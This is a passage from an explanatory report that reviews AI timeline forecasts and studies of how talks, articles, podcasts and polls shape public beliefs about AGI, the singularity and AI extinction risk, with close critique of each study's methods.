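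2029 is still an early date for AGI as LEAP defines it. Even assuming it arrives this century, the typical expert puts the chance of reaching it by 2039 at only one in four. 2029 is no longer an unusual prediction for the Turing test, which is a lower bar, and some specialists also expect sweeping automation at about that time. FutureSearch tracked forecasters who publish and revise their dates for AI that can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It reports that two of the forecasters behind "AI 2027" moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a later forecast from the same group, shortened its timelines slightly. It starts from a narrower milestone, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

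The LEAP answers may already be out of date. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, before either mathematical result. Experts in the survey also predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

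*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons, whereas a podcast guest usually has a few seconds to answer. But a superforecaster interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* was modest about the method. He said the question about the mathematics prizes had not felt unusually hard, but whether it was would depend on how accurate people's forecasts turned out to be.

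### What a track record covers

A success rate is most informative about predictions that resemble the ones in the sample. Kurzweil's combined figure mixes subjects he predicted quite well with others he predicted badly. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, and his failed predictions about virtual reality fit that description.

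Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing have also slipped. Luu notes that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, which would put off death indefinitely. By 2016, fifteen years after that forecast, he was giving 2029 for the same milestone, eighteen years later than his original date.

This matters for his two main dates. Human-level AI by 2029 is chiefly a forecast about software. The singularity of 2045, as he now defines it, depends on connecting brains to computers, which involves both hardware and biology. A listener who hears "86%" just before both dates can't tell from that figure that his record supports the first date more than the second.

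Audits also favour people who never commit to specific predictions. FutureSearch says that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and seldom update the ones they do make. Kurzweil gave dates for his predictions and has had to defend them ever since. Altman said in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity", but nobody can judge whether he was right because he attached no test to the claim.

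Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 is similarly hard to judge. He and Kapor negotiated elaborate rules for their bet on the Turing test, but no one has agreed on how to tell whether people have become a million times more intelligent. Even if all his predictions about laptops and translation software had been correct, they would be little evidence for that claim. There is no agreed test for AGI either, so LEAP asks whether most of its panellists think AGI exists. A vote could settle a singularity forecast in the same way.

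The closest thing so far is another LEAP question, about where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' effects on society. Level 8 is comparable to electricity, and level 10, the highest, to the rise of humans. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Unlike "the singularity is near", these forecasts have a date and a probability, but scoring them in 2040 will still require a judgment about whether AI has mattered as much as the rise of humans.

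## Experiments on what audiences take away

To find out whether audiences understand and believe a forecast, researchers show people a talk, an article or a headline and record what they think afterwards. These experiments differ from audits, which measure how often forecasts come true.

### Why random assignment matters

Suppose people who have heard a long interview with Kurzweil expect human-level AI sooner than people who haven't. The interview may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen it because they already took the idea seriously. A researcher can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to hear the interview or not. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in age, schooling, optimism and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any clear difference afterwards is probably an effect of the interview.

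Questioning the same people before and after a podcast, without a randomly assigned comparison group, is a poor way to measure its effect. In an invented example, listeners to a podcast about AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% beforehand and 28% afterwards. A second group, randomly assigned to hear a podcast about gardening, went from 20% to 25%, perhaps because the first questionnaire got them thinking about AI. The AI podcast therefore added only 3 points, but a researcher without the gardening group would have reported 8.

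An experiment's findings also depend on whether it measures concern, confidence or understanding. *Concern* is how likely or how bad people think an outcome is. *Confidence* is how sure they are of their own answer. *Understanding* is whether they can correctly say what the speaker claimed and why. Someone who read only the headlines about Jensen Huang and AGI might have become more worried about AI, and more certain that the worry was justified, while wrongly believing Huang had said that AI could do any job. By contrast, the Leiden student who merged Kurzweil's two dates misunderstood his prediction but hardly believed it.

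### A book event at Harvard

The nearest thing to a test of a long interview was an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues, including the argument that language models may capture human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they are trained on human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

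Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared how 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that outsiders mostly left AI companies alone.

| Answer | Before | After |
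|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share putting the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Share "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Share strongly agreeing that the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees chose ranges instead of exact numbers, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone who chose 60–80% as answering 70%. The median therefore jumped 20 points when it crossed into the next range, although the mean rose by only 6. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

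Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. People who had heard "a great deal" changed theirs by 3 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have taken more from the counterarguments, but they call the finding tentative, which is appropriate because only two experts changed their estimates.

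The timing of one question weakens the comparison between newcomers and experts. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known "before today." People surprised by the talk may have decided they had known very little, while those who heard nothing new may have considered themselves experts. Either reaction would make newcomers appear to change their views more than experts, even if earlier knowledge made no difference.

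Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if attendees tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but no comparison group heard a different talk, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of answering twice or of spending an hour in a sympathetic crowd. One author gave the talk and the other ran the conversation. They concede that attendees may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, though anonymous answers would have reduced it.

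The audience was unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5%. People who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more open to its argument than most people are. Another 40 people answered the first questionnaire but not the second. If some of them left early because the argument bored or annoyed them, the matched sample is missing some of the people it persuaded least.

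Attendees who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign of greater clarity, but a skilful speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern. The researchers didn't ask anyone to explain why AI might cause extinction, or to state the best objection, so their survey can't show whether attendees left with a better understanding.

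The 70% figure can mislead when repeated without the question's wording. The summary "Harvard audience sees 70% chance of human extinction" would leave out disempowerment, which might be the outcome many attendees had in mind, and the assumption that nobody restrains the companies. It would also omit that the question set no deadline.

### News items about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, has used before-and-after tests to find out which media items make people think about extinction from AI. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first round, in which Alexia Georgiadis tested ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read one article or watched one video. Across all groups, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

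In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction before and after seeing an item. The researchers counted a participant's "awareness" as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up. By this measure, an item from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of its audience, and two from Fox News raised it in about 30%.

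Almost any item would pass this test, because people who have just read about AI causing extinction will remember AI when asked about extinction a few minutes later, whether or not the article convinced them. The measure also counts people who moved AI up the list without subtracting those who moved it down. The group's question about concern is better in that respect because it averages everyone's answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, average concern rose by 1.5 points for the items from *The Economist* and CNN and by 0.7 for a Fox News video.

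The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from a trusted outlet. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with under two-thirds for Fox News. But trust in *Time* can't explain why the two *Time* articles among the seven items had such different effects. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item, while an article by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Each item also had only 50 participants, so the difference between 52% and 48% is two people.

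In a still simpler pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, and 52% then reported that they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. This method relies on people to judge how much their own views changed, but they may not remember what they thought three minutes earlier, and the question makes it obvious which answer the researcher is interested in.

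The Existential Risk Observatory has also repeated its question about extinction over several years without showing people anything first. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who mention AI grew from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. The post gives faster AI progress and heavy coverage of rogue AI as possible reasons, but the trend alone can't separate the effect of events from the effect of their coverage. The title also claims more than the evidence supports, since it refers to the US public but the 300 respondents came from an online panel. The post itself cautions that the 34% alone is not "a very meaningful number".

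### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of Goode's worry that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from present problems. They ran three randomized experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three included American participants, and the second also included British ones.

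Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Many people read no further than the headline, so the experiment resembles ordinary exposure to news more closely than an evening lecture does.

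The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still rated present harms as the more likely danger. Under the distraction hypothesis, extinction headlines should also lower people's ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
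|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of 69 false hypotheses would appear statistically significant by chance.

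In the only row clearly different from zero, extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too, which is the opposite of distraction. The drop of 0.42 in the second experiment narrowly misses the threshold, but it did not recur in the larger third one. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker result than the paper's title, which states that these stories "do not distract". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

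The experiments also don't test part of Goode's worry, that extinction stories divert money or front-page coverage from other AI problems. A reader can worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but a foundation can't spend the same money on both. To test for this diversion, researchers would have to study funders and editors.

Concern may not lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public campaigns, and that people respond more to nearer threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. That fits the higher ratings Hoes and Gilardi found for present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations involved in campaigns and advocacy, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in which message campaigns adopt.

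### Experts and popular texts

Experts barely moved at the Harvard event, but only ten of them were there. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned a larger group and assigned their reading at random. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each received one of four texts:

- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell explains why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals
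- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." They became slightly more worried on average, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. The experts rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

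Field thinks the experts' reluctance to change their minds reflects two settled worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. If the change in people's answers between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two groups of that size would typically differ by about a quarter of a point by chance alone. An effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found among the public would be indistinguishable from that chance variation.

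Asked in writing what was implausible about the reading, one expert objected to its talk of "OOM-level improvements in X-years" (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) and likened this to the thinking "that Kurzweil used in his books". Field doesn't record which text the expert read, but orders of magnitude are central to Aschenbrenner's argument. Another respondent complained that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than physics allows.

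The complaint about extrapolation is fair, but the expert summarizes Kurzweil unfairly by leaving out his separate forecast about software. The summary has Kurzweil expecting human-level intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. So even specialists can resist a new argument because it resembles a half-remembered version of an old one.

### Wording and substance

Other experimenters have varied how an article presents the same subject. In an early example, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions into four versions. One stressed benefits, one stressed dangers, one included both, and one included neither. Obozintsev randomly assigned them to 176 students at an American university.

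The versions of the article made no clear difference to how safe the students thought AI was or whether they feared it might threaten human existence. The only significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt the most hope and enthusiasm. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because Obozintsev tested 12 outcomes for three kinds of effect each, and one or two of those 36 tests should come out significant even if the versions had no effect. Obozintsev also could not check whether the students had read the article. The dangers it described were prying by insurers and employers, which would not give readers a new reason to fear extinction.

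When Obozintsev asked the students to say in their own words what came to mind when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet". They did so whichever version of the short article about emotion-reading software they had read. Evidently they already had this picture of AI, and reading the article did not replace it. Cultivation theory would predict this, but one question asked at one moment can't prove that the picture came from films.

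Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the common complaint that AI journalism misleads the public by describing machines as if they were people. They gave American readers packets of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like wording, such as the remark that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the others referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Readers then answered questions on topics including losing control of AI, the replacement of workers and AI's effect on society. On 12 of 13 outcomes, the combined results favoured no difference between the two wordings.

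A fifth packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about catastrophic risk, including a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The 97 people who read it had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society afterwards. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. Their trust in safety testing also fell. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to the singularity that Hou and colleagues measured.

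The two measures behind those last results, on safety testing and loss of control, used different questions before and after the reading to avoid repetition. Everyone got the questions in the same order, so a harder set at the end could look like a change of mind or conceal one. Hou and colleagues also compared the "Doomsday" readers only with their own earlier answers. Because all five packets were assigned at random, comparing these readers with people who read a neutral packet was possible and would have given stronger evidence.

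Even so, an article's substance seems to matter more than whether it says that machines "think". Nobody has tested what happens when a journalist drops a condition from a forecast or replaces its definition, but these changes alter the substance, so they are more likely to matter than the choice of verb.

### Podcasts and video

Experimenters have mostly used articles and headlines, not podcasts. The Existential Risk Observatory called for tests of podcasts in 2023. The closest experiment to such a test is *GenPod* (Ku, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), though its podcast was about food-delivery workers and Olympic sports fans rather than AI or the future. *GenPod* used AI to produce two versions of the news podcast and randomly assigned 66 people to hear one. The version that stressed solutions reduced listeners' negative emotions more than the version that stressed problems.

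The framing of a podcast can therefore affect listeners' mood. But each episode in the experiment lasted less than four minutes and had two synthetic hosts, so the experiment can't show how listeners respond to two hours with a host they have followed for years and perhaps trust more than any newspaper.

In the Observatory's first round of tests, videos had larger effects than articles, but their content also differed, so format may not explain the gap. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment in international relations, compared an AI-generated video with two written versions and a version that combined text and pictures. The video did not produce the strongest emotional response, although the researchers had expected it to. A polished human-made documentary might produce a stronger response.

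In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a larger video experiment with a planned 1,500 participants. Some would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, others would watch one on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group would watch one on an unrelated economics topic. The registration lists no results. The experiment covers only the economic part of the singularity debate, but it improves on most earlier studies by including a control video and a check that participants understood what they had watched.

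### What people understood

Researchers have measured concern far more often than understanding.

| Study | Random comparison | Concern | Confidence | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Field | Yes | Yes | No | Only self-rated familiarity |
| Obozintsev | Yes | Yes | No | No |
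| Hou and colleagues | Yes for wording, no for "Doomsday" | Yes | No | A reading test, used to exclude people |

Self-rated familiarity is a poor guide to understanding. Only 21% of Field's experts said they knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field didn't ask them to define it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll with a similar limitation. Its organisers showed Americans one of several arguments about AI risk and asked whether they understood it, but someone who misunderstood the argument could sincerely answer yes. The organisers call the poll "small and scrappy" and found its results very confusing.

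Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring understanding. They asked readers nine factual questions about the articles, such as what "goal drift" meant, and excluded from the analysis anyone who answered fewer than seven correctly. They used the test only to screen out careless readers, so it doesn't show which packet of articles people understood better.

Both versions of the packet on language models came with the same test. Of 200 people who read the human-like version, 175 passed, compared with 162 of 200 who read the other. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it were real, the wording that critics call misleading would also have made the articles easier to follow, and writers would have to weigh one effect against the other.

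Participants in these studies answered questions about AI, AGI, superintelligence or extinction. None of the studies reports what people think "singularity" means or whether they expect one. A rise in someone's estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't show whether they expect machines to redesign themselves or people to merge with AI in 2045. No comparable study has tested how Kurzweil's optimistic version affects audiences.

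A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear Huang's two-minute exchange with Fridman, read a headline about it, or do neither. They could then ask what Huang said AI could do, whether the company had to last, and what chance he gave AI agents of building Nvidia. These questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone thinks of AGI. Researchers could separately ask whether people had become more worried and how sure they were.

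Researchers would also need to contact participants again later to see whether the effects last. Kestin and Soares, Field, Hoes and Gilardi, Obozintsev, and Hou and colleagues all took their final measurements in the same session as the reading or talk. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last, but the Observatory did not follow up with its own participants. Nobody knows whether the people who left the Harvard event with a higher estimate still held it a week later.

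## Surveys of media use and belief

Surveys are the main way to learn which media people choose and what they believe. They can reach people much more typical of the public than the audience at Harvard, but without random assignment they can't easily separate the effect of the media from people's reasons for choosing them.

### How many people podcasts reach

In August 2025, 54% of American adults said they had listened to a podcast in the past year. Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* also reports that 32% got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22% in 2020, though only 10% did so often. Adults under 50 were more likely to get news this way than older adults (39% compared with 24%).

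In a January 2026 survey of 2,050 people aged 12 and over, 45% listened to podcasts every week, up from 40% a year earlier, according to Net Influencer's *More than half of Americans now listen to podcasts monthly*. Americans now spend 40% of their spoken-word listening time on podcasts and 39% on talk radio, but radio still leads for news, 44% to 32%, according to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*.

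A few hosts have very large audiences. BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests* reports that in one week almost a quarter of people in the US saw content from Joe Rogan, who interviewed Kurzweil in 2024. The figure would include people who saw only a short clip of Rogan talking about something else, so it doesn't show how many heard Kurzweil.

The Reuters Institute's annual survey of news audiences in many countries uses a wider category, "news creators", for people who publish mainly through social and video networks and have some influence on public debate. The institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that 27% of respondents got information from them each week. People tended to find these creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional news media, but often less trustworthy and less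 impartial.

Pew Research Center found that most Americans who get news from podcasts don't trust it more than news from other sources. About 53% trusted it the same amount, 23% trusted it more and 23% trusted it less. Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to trust it more. These figures cover podcasts in general, so they don't rule out strong trust in a favourite host.

Audience figures like these show how many people could come across a forecast of the singularity, but not how many have or what they thought of it.

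### Mind uploading and science fiction

One closely related survey asked about two technologies from popular stories of the future, mind uploading and terraforming. Mind uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer, as Moravec and Kurzweil predict. Terraforming would change another planet so people could live there. In February 2024, communication researchers asked 1,015 American adults about both through the survey firm Qualtrics, which filled quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region.

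Respondents rated their support for developing each technology from 0 to 4 and its likelihood from 0 to 3. On average, they were mildly against mind uploading (1.72, with a midpoint of 2) but thought it slightly more likely than not (1.76, with a midpoint of 1.5). Asking people only whether they expect a technology therefore can't show whether they want it.

The researchers also asked how often people watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching, and how closely they followed news about science and technology. They measured each on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows how much people's answers differed with each one-point increase on these scales, after adjusting for overall viewing, politics, religion and demographic background.

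| Media habit | Support for mind uploading | Likelihood of mind uploading | Support for terraforming | Likelihood of terraforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching science fiction | +0.31 | No clear link | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Absorption in science fiction | No clear link | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Following science news | +0.42 | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.29 |

Science news had the strongest and most consistent links. The three-step difference between following it "not at all" and "very closely" corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 points in support for mind uploading and 0.9 points in its perceived likelihood. A three-step difference in viewing corresponds to 0.9 points in support.

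The figures for watching science fiction include any indirect link through absorption in the story. For terraforming, this indirect link accounts for almost all of the association between viewing and support (0.15 of 0.16). The researchers suggest that people who lose themselves in a story argue with it less. But they asked about absorption only if people watched science fiction at least a few times a month, and scored everyone else as zero. The absorption scale therefore partly measures viewing, which makes the two hard to separate.

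People who watched more science fiction were more favourable to mind uploading, even though many of these stories are frightening. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", a man keeps copied minds as imprisoned servants, although another episode, "San Junipero", reunites two dead lovers in a simulated world. Frightening stories may make a technology vivid and desirable, or people who already like the idea may seek the stories out.

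Total time spent watching television and films did not correlate significantly with any of the four answers. Any cultivation effect would have to come from a particular kind of story, not from heavy viewing in general. How important religion was to people didn't predict their answers either. Someone who regards uploading as a substitute for heaven might have expected less religious people to be keener on it.

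The researchers acknowledge that attitudes might influence media habits, but they think few people can have strong enough views on mind uploading to determine what they watch. That is reasonable, but it overlooks the simpler possibility that a general interest in technology leads the same people to follow science news, enjoy science fiction and welcome mind uploading. The researchers did not adjust for this interest, and their question about how closely people follow science and technology news comes close to measuring it.

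### A correlation without a media effect

An invented example shows how far prior interest in technology could mislead a pollster. Among 1,000 people, 400 are interested in technology and 600 are not. Half of the interested people listen to technology podcasts, compared with a tenth of the others. Interest also affects belief: 60% of interested people expect a singularity by 2045, compared with 20% of the others. Listening to the podcasts does not change anyone's belief.

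| Group | Listeners | Listeners who expect it | Non-listeners | Non-listeners who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Not interested | 60 | 12 (20%) | 540 | 108 (20%) |
| Everyone | 260 | 132 (51%) | 740 | 228 (31%) |

In the bottom row, listeners are 20 percentage points more likely than non-listeners to expect the singularity. The gap appears because most listeners come from the interested group and most non-listeners do not. Within the interested group, listeners and non-listeners are equally likely to expect it.

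This comparison is only as reliable as its measure of interest. Suppose the questionnaire misclassifies a quarter of interested people and a quarter of uninterested people. Among those labeled interested, 56% of listeners and 41% of non-listeners would expect the singularity. Among those labeled uninterested, the figures would be 41% and 24%. After controlling for measured interest, the pollster would still find gaps of 15 and 17 points, even though the podcasts in this example have no effect on belief.

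Confounding can also hide a real effect. If podcasts made people expect the singularity but attracted many committed sceptics, listeners and non-listeners might give the same answers on average.

### Following the same people over time

One way to reduce the problem is to question the same people twice and see whose opinions change. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned a nationally representative panel of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

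By autumn, people who had followed technology news nearly every day in March had become about 0.3 points more favourable to AI than people who had followed it less than a few times a month. Watching science fiction and talking about technology did not predict a change on their own. These results are adjusted for each person's earlier opinion, so they are better evidence of influence than a single survey can offer.

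Adjusting for the answers doesn't remove the confounding entirely. Three questions measure an opinion imperfectly, so some of the original difference between people remains, much as it did with the faulty measure of interest in the invented example. People interested in technology may also have come to view AI more favorably that summer for reasons other than the news, such as using it more. More than a third of the original sample did not take part in the second round.

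Brewer and colleagues then tested whether the three habits worked in combination. Coding each from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day), they obtained results that imply this formula for the change in support that goes with one more step of science fiction viewing:

0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

The result is +0.20 for someone who follows technology news nearly every day but seldom talks about technology, and −0.25 for someone who talks about it nearly every day but seldom follows the news. The same films could therefore be associated with growing support in one person and growing opposition in another. Perhaps the news gives viewers hopeful examples to compare with the films, while people dwell on the frightening ones in conversation. The combinations improved how well the model explained people's later opinions by less than one percentage point, so they need confirmation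 in another sample.

News coverage in the study period stressed AI's benefits more often than its dangers, by 55% to 33%. If regular readers absorb the prevailing tone, as Brewer and colleagues think, following AI news could be associated with falling support for AI once coverage becomes more negative. The data from 2020 therefore can't show how following AI news affects opinion now.

### What comes to mind first

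The 2020 survey also asked people what they first thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence". Almost half gave a general answer about science and technology, most often "robots". About 13% mentioned a danger, 11% a work of science fiction and 9% a benefit. Only 56 of the 1,936 people, about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or an AI takeover, and 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

These answers are much calmer than those of Obozintsev's students, most of whom described a threat to humanity. They came from a national sample rather than a group of students, and the researchers may also have sorted the answers differently. A coder can't tell whether someone who says "robots" is picturing a vacuum cleaner or a Terminator.

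Respondents nevertheless named dangers more often than benefits, whereas journalists wrote about benefits more often. Respondents who regularly followed technology news were more likely to mention both, and less likely to mention science fiction. This suggests that they had picked up journalists' themes but not the balance between them.

Science fiction viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to mention danger, which suggests that people can remember Skynet, the hostile AI in The Terminator, without expecting something like it to become real.

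Other research finds a closer connection between fiction and belief. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) used focus groups and an online survey of 1,222 Americans for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. They found that public knowledge of AI was patchy, and that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about AI in reality. This relationship is compatible with films teaching people about AI, but also with people judging films by what they already think. For example, someone who already fears AI may find a film about dangerous robots realistic.

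### What Americans expect from AI

Most Americans are wary of AI, and their views hardly changed during a year of bold claims from the industry. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%, so the changes are about the size of the sampling error. Between the two surveys, Huang said that AGI had been achieved, and Altman said that OpenAI had "basically" built it.

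Despite that stability, the Existential Risk Observatory found that more people now name AI when asked about human extinction. Coverage may have made people think more about extinction without changing how they feel about AI in daily life, a pattern consistent with agenda-setting theory.

In Anthropic's Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, more respondents worried about AI taking jobs than about rogue AI. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, reports that 64% worried about AI taking jobs, 56% about people depending on it to think and 52% about misinformation. Respondents also worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism far more often than about AI acting on its own.

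A podcast interview gives a somewhat different impression. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the host Robert Wiblin about a "night and day" gap between the public and AI insiders. The published summary of their conversation says that the public's fears include AI being "fundamentally uncontrollable". The two accounts may still be consistent, because a person can call AI uncontrollable without imagining a machine with plans of its own. They may mean that governments can't regulate it or that nobody can stop criminals from using it.

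The polls on the economy are also compatible, although they look contradictory. In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults, described in Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026), people expected AI to increase economic growth but not employment. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 21% of the public has a positive view of AI's effect on the economy, compared with 69% of experts. Someone could easily expect AI to increase growth and still not view its economic effect positively, because faster growth need not benefit workers.

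Berkowitz's overall score for public sentiment, 42 out of 100, combines responses to six statements. It means that opinion is more negative than positive, not that 42% of Americans like AI.

### The public and the staff of an AI company

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the public and its own employees mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists samples of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

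The expectations about their own work were just as far apart.

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| AI already cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

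The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only members of the public who use AI at work.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The researchers therefore think the groups disagree about AI's future abilities, not about how the labour market works. To explain the gap to listeners, an interviewer would do better to ask executives why they expect AI to improve so quickly than whether automation eliminates jobs.

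The reason the staff expect so much more is harder to establish. They use the technology intensively and may know about unreleased models. But people who expected rapid progress were more likely to join an AI company, just as interested people were more likely to choose the podcasts in the invented example. Many employees also have a financial stake in the company's success. Any of these could produce the 52-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries.

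The researchers also fed people's answers into an economic model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. According to the Korean summary, differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. The model calculated the 5.4% figure from answers about other things, so it would be wrong to report that Americans expect 5.4% growth.

### What people say at greater length

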